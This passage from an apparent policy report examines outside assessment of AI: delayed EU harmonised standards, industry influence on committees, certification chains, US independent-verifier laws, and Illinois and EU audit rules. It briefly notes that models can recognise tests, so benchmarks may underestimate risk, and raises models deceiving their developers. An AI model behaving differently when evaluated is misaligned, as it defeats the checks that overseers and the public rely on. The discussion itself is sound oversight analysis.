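| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft out for comment in May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of data | In development |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy | In development |

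All of these are for high-risk systems. The Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the companies at the centre of the debate over outside assessment have no harmonised standard to follow.

### Three and a half years for one standard

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. That allowed 23 months for work that, according to NTIA, usually takes ISO about three years. The drafters also had to start before the law was final, because the EU did not publish the AI Act until July 2024.

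In February 2025 the European Commission had about a dozen officials review all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The committees missed the April deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August, and the committees missed that deadline too.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to cut some steps from the development of standards. Normally a draft goes out for public comment, the committee revises it, and national members then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee could now skip the formal vote if the public comment round went well, and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary.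 They also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

The draft of EN 18286 went out for comment on 30 October 2025. A catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not skip that step. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The process took 41 months from the Commission's request.

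By then METR had tested GPT-5 and reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. A benchmark chosen in 2023 would have been useless for judging either model, but a rule requiring companies to write down a test plan and its limits would have suited both. Committees that work at this pace should probably write procedures and list the specific tests in separate documents that can be revised in weeks.

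The late standards also helped delay parts of the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists them among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

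Even the new dates leave companies little time to prepare. The cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after adoption, and if the cybersecurity standard takes as long, companies will have seven or eight months to put it into practice before the first deadline.

### Writing standards before the science is settled

Cotra complains that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. This is even more worrying for standards than for audits, because an auditor who discovers that a test is poor can change it next month, while a standards committee may need years. Until the committee replaces the test, a European company that uses it could have a presumption of conformity and little legal reason to use a better one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that benchmarks can underestimate the risk from the systems that most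 need checking, because models can recognise tests.

Drafters can avoid this by not naming a test. The EN 18286 draft requires companies to align their tests with best practice, which can improve without a new edition of the standard. The drawback, as in the allergy example, is that the company gets to choose the test. Under EU law, the European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a bad standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its legal effect.

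A standard can also be useful before anyone agrees on a pass mark. Since 2002, NIST has tested facial recognition software from private companies and published the results. NTIA credits this work with revealing differences in accuracy by race and gender across many algorithms. To do this, NIST had to measure every product in the same way, but it did not have to decide how large a difference was acceptable.

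A similar approach might suit tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Companies would report results in a common format, with enough detail for others to repeat the test, and nobody would treat a good score as a pass. The objection is much weaker for standards on things people already know how to check, such as whether a company keeps logs or investigates failures. The lack of a science of alignment would be a poor reason to delay those standards.

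### Industry on the committees

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee writing the AI standards. The group said that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for.

The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is better than the complaint implies, but outsiders can't check the figure or find out who pays the independents, because the membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every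 meeting for years.

A body that represents small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and has contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU helps to pay for this participation. It gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, for work on all kinds of standards, not just AI. The organisations still find the process long and expensive.

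The Commission also defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users. The work does need technical knowledge, because a committee without engineers would write tests that don't work. But that expertise doesn't give companies a special claim to decide how many missed allergies are too many.

Transparency looks easier to fix than influence. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public has a right to see finished harmonised standards, but not whether that right covers the preparatory papers. The Commission argues that it must refuse access to those papers because disclosure would harm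 the standards bodies' commercial interests.

European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration and finds that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She still urged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open. Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would be an easy first step, and the committee would lose little expertise as a result.

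International standards have a similar problem. NTIA counted more than $1,700 in fees to read the ISO and IEEE standards that people cited in its consultation. (IEEE is a professional body for engineers that also writes standards.) One relevant draft, on assessing the impact of AI systems, was available to the public only through a member of ISO.

### Rewarding paperwork

Complete records of how a company built a product don't show that the product is good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They found that a system could satisfy all three and still bring no measurable benefit to its users. They gave ISO/IEC 42001 the lowest of three scores on whether it assesses real-world impact.

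The Digital Trust Council published the paper to argue for a new kind of certification, so it had a reason to find fault with existing kinds. Its proposal that certifiers demand evidence that a system does good, as well as that it avoids harm, is also debatable, because a hospital may be better placed than a certifier to judge whether a summariser is worth having. But customers will learn little about how a product performs from a certificate about the supplier's procedures.

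The records help later assessors. METR's questions about training pressure led to a correction because Anthropic could check its records. A company can also reuse a good process for investigating faults on its next model, when the old test results no longer apply.

It therefore makes sense to treat a process certificate as a sign that a company is ready for a proper assessment, and then to test the product. The European Commission seems to want the European standards to be more concrete. Its checklist for reviewing them favours reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence. The draft cybersecurity standard is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. If the other drafts do the same, a company will find it harder to comply by writing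 a lenient limit into its own test plan.

### Faster substitutes

A harmonised standard normally goes through public comment, a vote by national members and a review by the European Commission, and elected politicians can object to it afterwards. Codes of practice, company safety frameworks and private certification schemes are quicker largely because they skip some or all of these steps.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a standard. The Commission presents it as a comparable way to comply with the law, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. The Code also left some difficult questions of interpretation unresolved. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026) provides a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for interpreting just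 one commitment, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. A standards committee would have debated this kind of detail before publication.

A developer can write a safety framework around its own models and revise it as soon as it learns something, faster than any committee could. An auditor can check whether the company kept its promises, but the company wrote those promises and can weaken them when they become inconvenient. Two companies may also define a dangerous capability so differently that nobody can compare their results. Common rules, such as the standards for internal controls planned under the White House Accord, could reduce that problem, provided the companies don't end up setting them.

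A private group can also write a standard without waiting for an official body, as the AI Evaluator Forum did with AEF-1. Private certification schemes add a mark that customers can recognise. IEEE runs CertifAIEd, and the Swiss Digital Initiative developed the Digital Trust Label. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments and rated only the Digital Trust Label as a strong signal to the market.

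A voluntary scheme can become close to compulsory if enough buyers insist on it. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data, spread without any law after large customers began to require it from suppliers. Hospitals could do the same for clinical AI if they agreed on what to ask for.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also borrow from LEED, which rates green buildings at four levels and gives partial credit in areas such as energy and water. Partial credit seems risky for AI. Good insulation can fairly make up for some wasted water in a building, but excellent documentation should not make up for a summariser that misses allergies. A scheme could prevent this by setting minimum safety scores that no other strength can offset.

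Competition between certification schemes could be a bigger problem. A company that fails one can apply to another, as banks did with credit rating agencies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want schemes to disclose conflicts of interest, answer to people who represent the public, and check regularly that different certifiers reach consistent results. A scheme is unlikely to enforce those rules reliably on itself, so someone outside it has to check the certifiers.

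## Who licenses and checks the assessors

Established industries usually check their certifiers through a chain. A government recognises an accreditor, which approves an assessor, which certifies a company. A hospital that relies on a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore relying on the assessor, the accreditor and the government.

### The chain of trust

| Link | What it checks | How it can fail |
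|---|---|---|
| Government recognises an accreditor | Whether the accreditor is competent and free of commercial pressure | Officials rarely look again, or let accreditors compete by being lenient |
| Accreditor approves an assessor | Whether the assessor has qualified staff, sound procedures and controls on conflicts of interest | The accreditor reads the files without finding out whether the assessor catches real faults |
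| Assessor certifies a company | Whether the company or product meets a standard | The assessor announces its visits, trusts the company's documents or fears losing the client |

Britain recognises a single national accreditor, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Each EU country also has at most one, which may not make a profit or compete with the others. The United States has several. Accreditors from different countries inspect one another so that a certificate from one country counts in others.

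Each organisation in the chain mostly examines the one directly below it. An accreditor may watch a certifier at work, but it seldom looks for faults the certifier missed. If a company fools its certifier, the organisations further up will probably not notice.

### The French breast implants

In Europe, private firms called notified bodies approve the riskier medical devices. A national authority designates each firm, but manufacturers choose and pay the firm, which can be from any EU country. A certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU.

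The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to check its quality procedures and the design of its breast implants, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. The inspectors never ordered a test of an implant or checked PIP's business records, which might have shown how little of the approved gel it was buying. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

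TÜV had a valid designation, qualified staff and documented procedures, so a check on its competence would probably have found little wrong. The fraud succeeded because of when TÜV visited and what it looked at. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless they saw signs that a device might break the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. An AI company could try to deceive its auditor in a similar way by showing it one version of a model and using another internally.

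Manufacturers could also shop around among notified bodies. In 2012, undercover journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant resembling one already recalled as dangerous, and found some willing to help them sell it.

The EU has since tightened its checks on both notified bodies and manufacturers. Experts from other countries and the European Commission now help examine a notified body before its own government designates it, and notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Many notified bodies lost or gave up their designation, and manufacturers had to wait for the rest. AI regulators may face the same choice between having strict assessors and having enough of them. The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems, but lets the makers of most others assess their own.

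### Testing whether an assessor can find faults

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general standard for firms that certify management systems. These include what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. An accreditor can use the standard to decide which firms are fit to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. This accreditation covers only a firm's ability to judge a company's procedures, so an accredited firm may still be bad at breaking a model's filter.

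Forensic science has a more direct check, the proficiency test, in which a laboratory analyses samples for which the organiser already knows the correct answers. Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for AI evaluators, run by organisers who meet another standard, ISO/IEC 17043. Where possible, the organisers would include the tests in routine work so that evaluators could not tell which cases were real.

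Such a test could estimate how often an auditor misses a flaw. Suppose a good auditor finds 90% of planted flaws and a weak one finds half. If the organiser plants three flaws and the auditor has to find them all, the good auditor passes 0.9³ = 73% of the time and the weak one 0.5³ = 12.5%. With ten flaws and a pass mark of eight, the figures are 93% and 5%. The longer test distinguishes the two much better, but it is expensive when each assessment takes weeks. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, as METR suspected of those in Anthropic's trials.

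A proficiency test also can't make a bad method reliable, so Kalkar and colleagues want research institutes to validate methods separately and evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered improving the quality of British assessors through government-backed certificates for individual professionals, for the processes they use or for whole firms. It found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, which gave it a reason to act.

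A process certificate would tell buyers what to expect from a service such as a bias audit. But assessors often combine several processes to suit the client, and certification is slow. DSIT cited a scheme for cybersecurity products in which certification took six months to a year on average. The department also worried that certifying a process would suggest that experts agreed on the best method when they did not.

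Firms' services vary so much that DSIT doubted anyone could write general requirements for all of them, and there were few standards to accredit firms against. UKAS had started a pilot, but only for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

DSIT therefore chose to start with the people who do the assessments. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires, followed by professional certification or a register. These might start with auditors, since auditing is relatively mature. But DSIT thought it might be too early to create a regulated professional body.

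Certifying individual evaluators first makes sense while methods are changing, because a skilled evaluator can learn a new test faster than a committee can certify it. But the auditors in Gujarat were also certified, and many still invented readings when the plants chose and paid them. Certifying an individual also doesn't establish whether their employer can keep a model secure or turn down a client that poses a conflict of interest.

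Kalkar and colleagues would check both firms and their staff. A firm could keep its designation only if its staff held current certificates, and the designation would cover only particular kinds of work. A firm approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess a model's ability to hack into companies. Small firms could meet lighter requirements or join a consortium in which one member is accountable for the result.

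### The American laws and bills of 2026

American legislators have started with firms, preferring the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers.

| Law or proposal | Who designates | The test | What can end a designation | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Expertise in assessing AI risks, capable staff and independence from the company assessed | Poor standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, bad records or security lapses | An audit counts as evidence in court but doesn't settle the case |
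| California AB 1405 (law) | The same agency, through a register | Supplying information and following rules of conduct | Breaking the rules | The official digest lists none |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | A plan for defining and measuring each risk | Ineffective checks, lost independence, or harm that exposes a faulty method | A verified company can use its good standing as evidence in some private lawsuits |
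| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Any of six findings, which make revocation compulsory | The official summary lists none for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Apparently independence and current methods, judging by the grounds for revocation | Lost independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance | IVOs have immunity from claims over models they audited, except for wilful misconduct |

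California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September. The bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria and procedures. Companies don't have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), but an IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

An earlier version of the law, described in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given companies civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. That would have been a serious mistake, because companies seeking immunity would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a careful company can still benefit from an audit, but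 a victim can show that the audit was poor.

AB 1405 covers more auditors and imposes fewer requirements on them. From January 2029, nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). (SB 813 uses that term for checks of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.) The digest mentions no test of competence, so the register is best treated as a way to identify and report auditors. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, a much weaker rule than the one in an earlier draft, which would have banned such jobs for a year afterwards. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that the 2025 version would cost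 $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state legislature's research office, OLR (2026), explains that each IVO applicant must propose its own definition of an acceptable risk, along with target levels and a way to measure them. A company that an IVO has verified can cite the verification in court if someone sues it over an injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for. It loses that right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. Verification does not help the company against the state's attorney general.

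The state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will be only 15 months old. That may be enough time to see whether companies take part, but hardly enough to see whether the verified models cause less harm.

Both federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their Great American AI Act appeared as a discussion draft in June, and the FRONTIER Act provides the legislative text for one part of it, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

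The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The requirement would take effect only once a licensed IVO could take on clients, a sensible precaution because there are so few assessors. The IVO would get unredacted records and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't negotiate over the findings first. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

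The bill is also the strictest about bad verifiers. If a model that an IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, the government would have to revoke the IVO's licence. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put warnings in writing. It may also lead to long reports full of minor warnings, because an IVO risks much more by omitting a warning than by including too many.

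The June draft takes nearly the opposite approach to liability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says that IVOs would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. There is a decent case for some protection, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor, and few would enter the market unprotected. But full immunity would remove one of the few penalties for carelessness that don't depend on a regulator's attention. A cap on damages would keep some of that penalty without making the work uninsurable.

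### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the theory behind IVOs in 2019. They called it a regulatory market, and it rests on three premises:

1. A government can state the outcome it wants even when it lacks the expertise to write technical rules.
2. Private verifiers will find better ways to check for that outcome, because they compete with one another.
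3. The government can tell which verifiers are achieving it, and take away the licences of those that aren't.

If all three hold, the public gets the outcome it voted for, and methods improve as fast as the industry does. The theory is appealing given that Europe took 41 months to finish one standard. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

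The first premise is reasonable, but the new laws hardly put it into practice. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, says that in the Connecticut pilot the state sets safety goals and experts check whether companies meet them. But under the pilot's application rules, the experts themselves propose the acceptable level of risk. The state then responds to their proposal and can reject it if it is too lax.

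The FRONTIER Act defines a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. That leaves the verifier to decide questions that a government is supposed to answer, such as how large a chance of fifty deaths is acceptable in exchange for a faster cure for a disease.

Competition is the weakest premise as long as companies choose their own verifiers. Better methods attract customers only if customers want them, and Europe's hip-implant sting and the credit rating agencies both suggest that some prefer a lenient assessor. The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the AI industry, but it has each developer retain an IVO rather than assigning one. If a public body assigned verifiers based on the quality of their past work, they would have to compete for that body's approval. This would probably be a better system, though it would be closer to government procurement than to the market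 that advocates describe.

The third premise depends on how often things go wrong. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the clients of a lax verifier cause one catastrophe in every 100 company-years, and the clients of a strict one cause one in every 1,000. A regulator starts out thinking that a particular verifier is equally likely to be either. After ten company-years without a catastrophe, the chance that the verifier is lax is

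0.99¹⁰ / (0.99¹⁰ + 0.999¹⁰) = 48%.

The regulator has learned almost nothing. Bringing the chance down to 5% would take about 325 company-years without a catastrophe, or 65 years for a verifier with five clients. The regulator would learn much more from a catastrophe, but far too late to prevent the harm.

Regulatory markets look promising for harms that happen every week. If a verifier approves note-summarising systems for hospitals, for example, a regulator could count the allergies the summaries missed within months and revoke the verifier's licence if its clients did badly. Both federal proposals would instead use regulatory markets for catastrophes, where the theory works worst.

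A regulator may also hesitate to use its power when there are few assessors. After Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left to audit most of the world's large companies. Three years later, US prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared that an indictment would leave only three. AI has even fewer assessors. If only two IVOs could assess a frontier developer, revoking one's licence would give the other a monopoly.

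Capture can start much earlier, when officials write the criteria. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things the state needs to learn, but their employers would benefit from an easy test. The FRONTIER Act would at least have Congress's auditors report each year on the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

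### Government evaluators

A government could do the assessments itself. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US's CAISI already test models, and the EU's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models.

The best argument for government evaluation is that the evaluator doesn't depend on the companies it assesses for business. It can also use secrets that no private firm should have, such as what intelligence agencies know about biological weapons or foreign hackers. A government can also act on what it finds. The British and American bodies mostly depend on companies' cooperation, but the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

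Governments are short of experts partly because of funding and pay rules, which legislators can change. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical staff above the normal federal scale.

Political pressure on government bodies is harder to fix. In 2025 a new US administration renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it a mission more focused on national security and American competitiveness. The UK's institute belongs to DSIT, which also promotes the British AI industry. A minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre may not welcome a report that the developer's model is dangerous. For reasons like these, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs might do better outside government, and they cite the example of ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering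 degrees.

They also say the body that designates assessors shouldn't carry out assessments, to avoid conflicts of interest. The draft would break this rule by having CAISI both evaluate AI systems and license IVOs. But a licensor that never tests a model may lose the ability to recognise a bad test. A small technical team that repeats some of the IVOs' work, without selling evaluations or competing for assignments, would preserve that skill with little risk of a conflict.

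### An industry self-regulator

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect their plants. The institute sends teams, including engineers from other operators, to examine each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

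The engineers know where a plant's problems are likely to be because they run similar plants. They also have a reason to be strict, since an accident anywhere hurts the whole industry. An AI version could start without waiting for the government to build up expertise, because the handful of frontier developers already have it.

But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by showing one another how they worked. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers read their training records, so the institute would need its own permanent inspectors. A government regulator could also shut down a nuclear plant, so an operator that received a bad grade had to worry about a shutdown.

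Finance has a similar arrangement with more formal powers. US brokers who deal with the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which examines them and can fine or expel them. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. Compulsory membership stops firms from leaving when they dislike the inspections, but it doesn't guarantee that the inspections are good. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme while his brokerage was a member, and the authority later admitted that its examiners had missed chances to investigate.

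### An auditor of auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year, reviews selected audits and publishes many of the faults it finds. It can also fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies.

In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Few investors could have found these faults themselves, because the audited companies had no wish to publicise them.

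Kalkar and colleagues propose similar inspections of IVOs. The oversight body would re-examine a random sample of assessments, the most consequential ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each assessment, accept it with corrections or declare it deficient. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new work while the body reviewed its designation.

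Checking a verifier's work directly is the best answer to the problem of rare catastrophes. A regulator can't wait 65 years to see whether a verifier's clients cause a disaster, but it can check this year whether the verifier tested the right model, followed up on odd results and drew conclusions the evidence supported. Financial regulators have thousands of audits to choose from, while an AI regulator might have ten a year and could review them all. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. It doesn't require this, though, and a busy official might not use the power until something went wrong.

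The bodies that inspect assessors also need oversight. KPMG hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, so that it could revise them beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that inspected every assessment would have no such list to leak, but it would still need to keep secret which tests it planned to repeat.

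### Assessors for the companies that use AI

The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk from an AI summariser that harmed patients one at a time in hospitals across the country would not qualify.

Kalkar and colleagues think most IVO proposals make this mistake. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A test of the underlying model can't answer these organisations' questions, and the same model may need very different scrutiny in different jobs. A company that uses it to draft emails probably needs no outside assessor, but one that uses it to screen job applicants might. Two members of the group organise a programme that tests AI in everyday use, so they have a stake in the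 idea, but the argument is sound.

The main argument against it is that expert assessors are scarce. A hospital can already turn to a medical regulator, sue its supplier or run its own trial, while a frontier developer's internal models have few other outside checks. If the same few experts had to assess both, the catastrophic risks should probably come first. But the two jobs call for different people. Someone who knows how nurses read a patient's notes may be the right person to assess the summariser, but would be little help in finding out whether a model deceives its developer.

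American law could divide the work this way. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit duties on developers but leave them free to regulate how organisations use AI. States could then concentrate on the common harms for which licensed verifiers are easiest to judge.

Assessors of these systems would still need information from the developer. A hospital's assessor can see the patients' notes and the staff's complaints, but usually not how the developer tested the model or what changed in the latest version. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Michigan state auditor's examination of the computer system at the state's unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time, which delayed the audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share what they know with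 any IVO that evaluates a product built on their models, under the same security rules as an assessment of the developer itself.

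## What makes companies accept outside assessment

Licensing gives companies assessors to hire, but in most places they don't have to hire one. The law firm Cooley (2026), which advises technology companies, warns that an audit report can point regulators to unresolved risks and to gaps between a company's policies and its practice. People who sue the company may also use the report as evidence. But Cooley also expects audits to catch weaknesses before they lead to lawsuits and to reassure customers and investors.

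### The company's decision

Suppose a clean report is worth *V* to a company, the company has a chance *s* of getting one, and the audit costs *C*. The findings also have a value of their own, *K*. This is positive if the audit catches a fault before it hurts anyone, and negative if the report mostly helps people who are suing. On average, the company gains

*sV* + *K* − *C*.

Here are some invented figures for two auditors whose clean reports look the same to outsiders.

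| Audit | Chance of passing | Value of a pass | Value of the findings | Price | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | $10 million | Nothing | $0.2 million | $9.3 million |
| Rigorous | 60% | $10 million | $1 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The company is better off with either audit than with none, but much better off with the lenient one. It would choose the rigorous audit only if a rigorous pass were worth more than about $17 million and a lenient pass were still worth $10 million. A customer or regulator who checks only whether a company has a certificate therefore creates demand for lenient audits.

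*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market also protects auditors who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

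According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must report each year whether the company has substantially complied, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. It needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and must follow best practice and "generally accepted auditing standards". The company then has 30 days to send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general and to publish a redacted copy with a summary.

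Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the company's duties under the Act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the safety plans that companies must write and publish. On this narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the company met its other duties, such as reporting incidents to the state.

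Companies set their own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous, and lax thresholds make it easier to get a favorable report.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and nobody else can sue under the Act. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue. If a clean report had no commercial value, the rigorous audit in the example above would cost the company a net $1 million, as much as the maximum first penalty for having no audit, while the lenient audit would cost $200,000. So the penalty is enough to make a company buy an audit, but the audit's quality depends on how strictly Illinois enforces the rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" won't help much, since few exist for the safety of frontier models.

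Publishing the audits may have more effect than the fines. Several developers will face the same legal questions every year, so readers can compare the answers, and an auditor who finds no problems at any developer will start to look careless.

Companies are also likely to prepare for audits. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, and Cooley advises clients to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A company that ran a trial audit under privilege could find its faults privately and fix them before the official audit. That would be good for safety, but the public would never learn what the trial audit found.

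A developer could avoid the law by leaving Illinois, but that would be expensive. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York, which have similar safety laws, make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is the larger threat to the audit requirement because it would override it. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never happen.

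### What the EU requires

Providers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance with the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require an outside check. They examine the system, sign a declaration that it complies and keep the records in case an authority asks for them.

| What the company sells | Who checks it beforehand | When the duties apply | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | December 2027 | National authorities |
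| High-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully follows harmonised standards; otherwise usually a notified body | December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | August 2028 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, plus outside evaluators if it follows the Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |

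The summariser might therefore get an outside check because it counts as a medical device, while a system that rejects job applicants gets none. Once a system is on sale, national authorities can still investigate it, order its withdrawal and fine its provider as heavily as the AI Office can fine a model's developer. A company that expects an investigation might voluntarily pay for an outside assessment to show that it took care.

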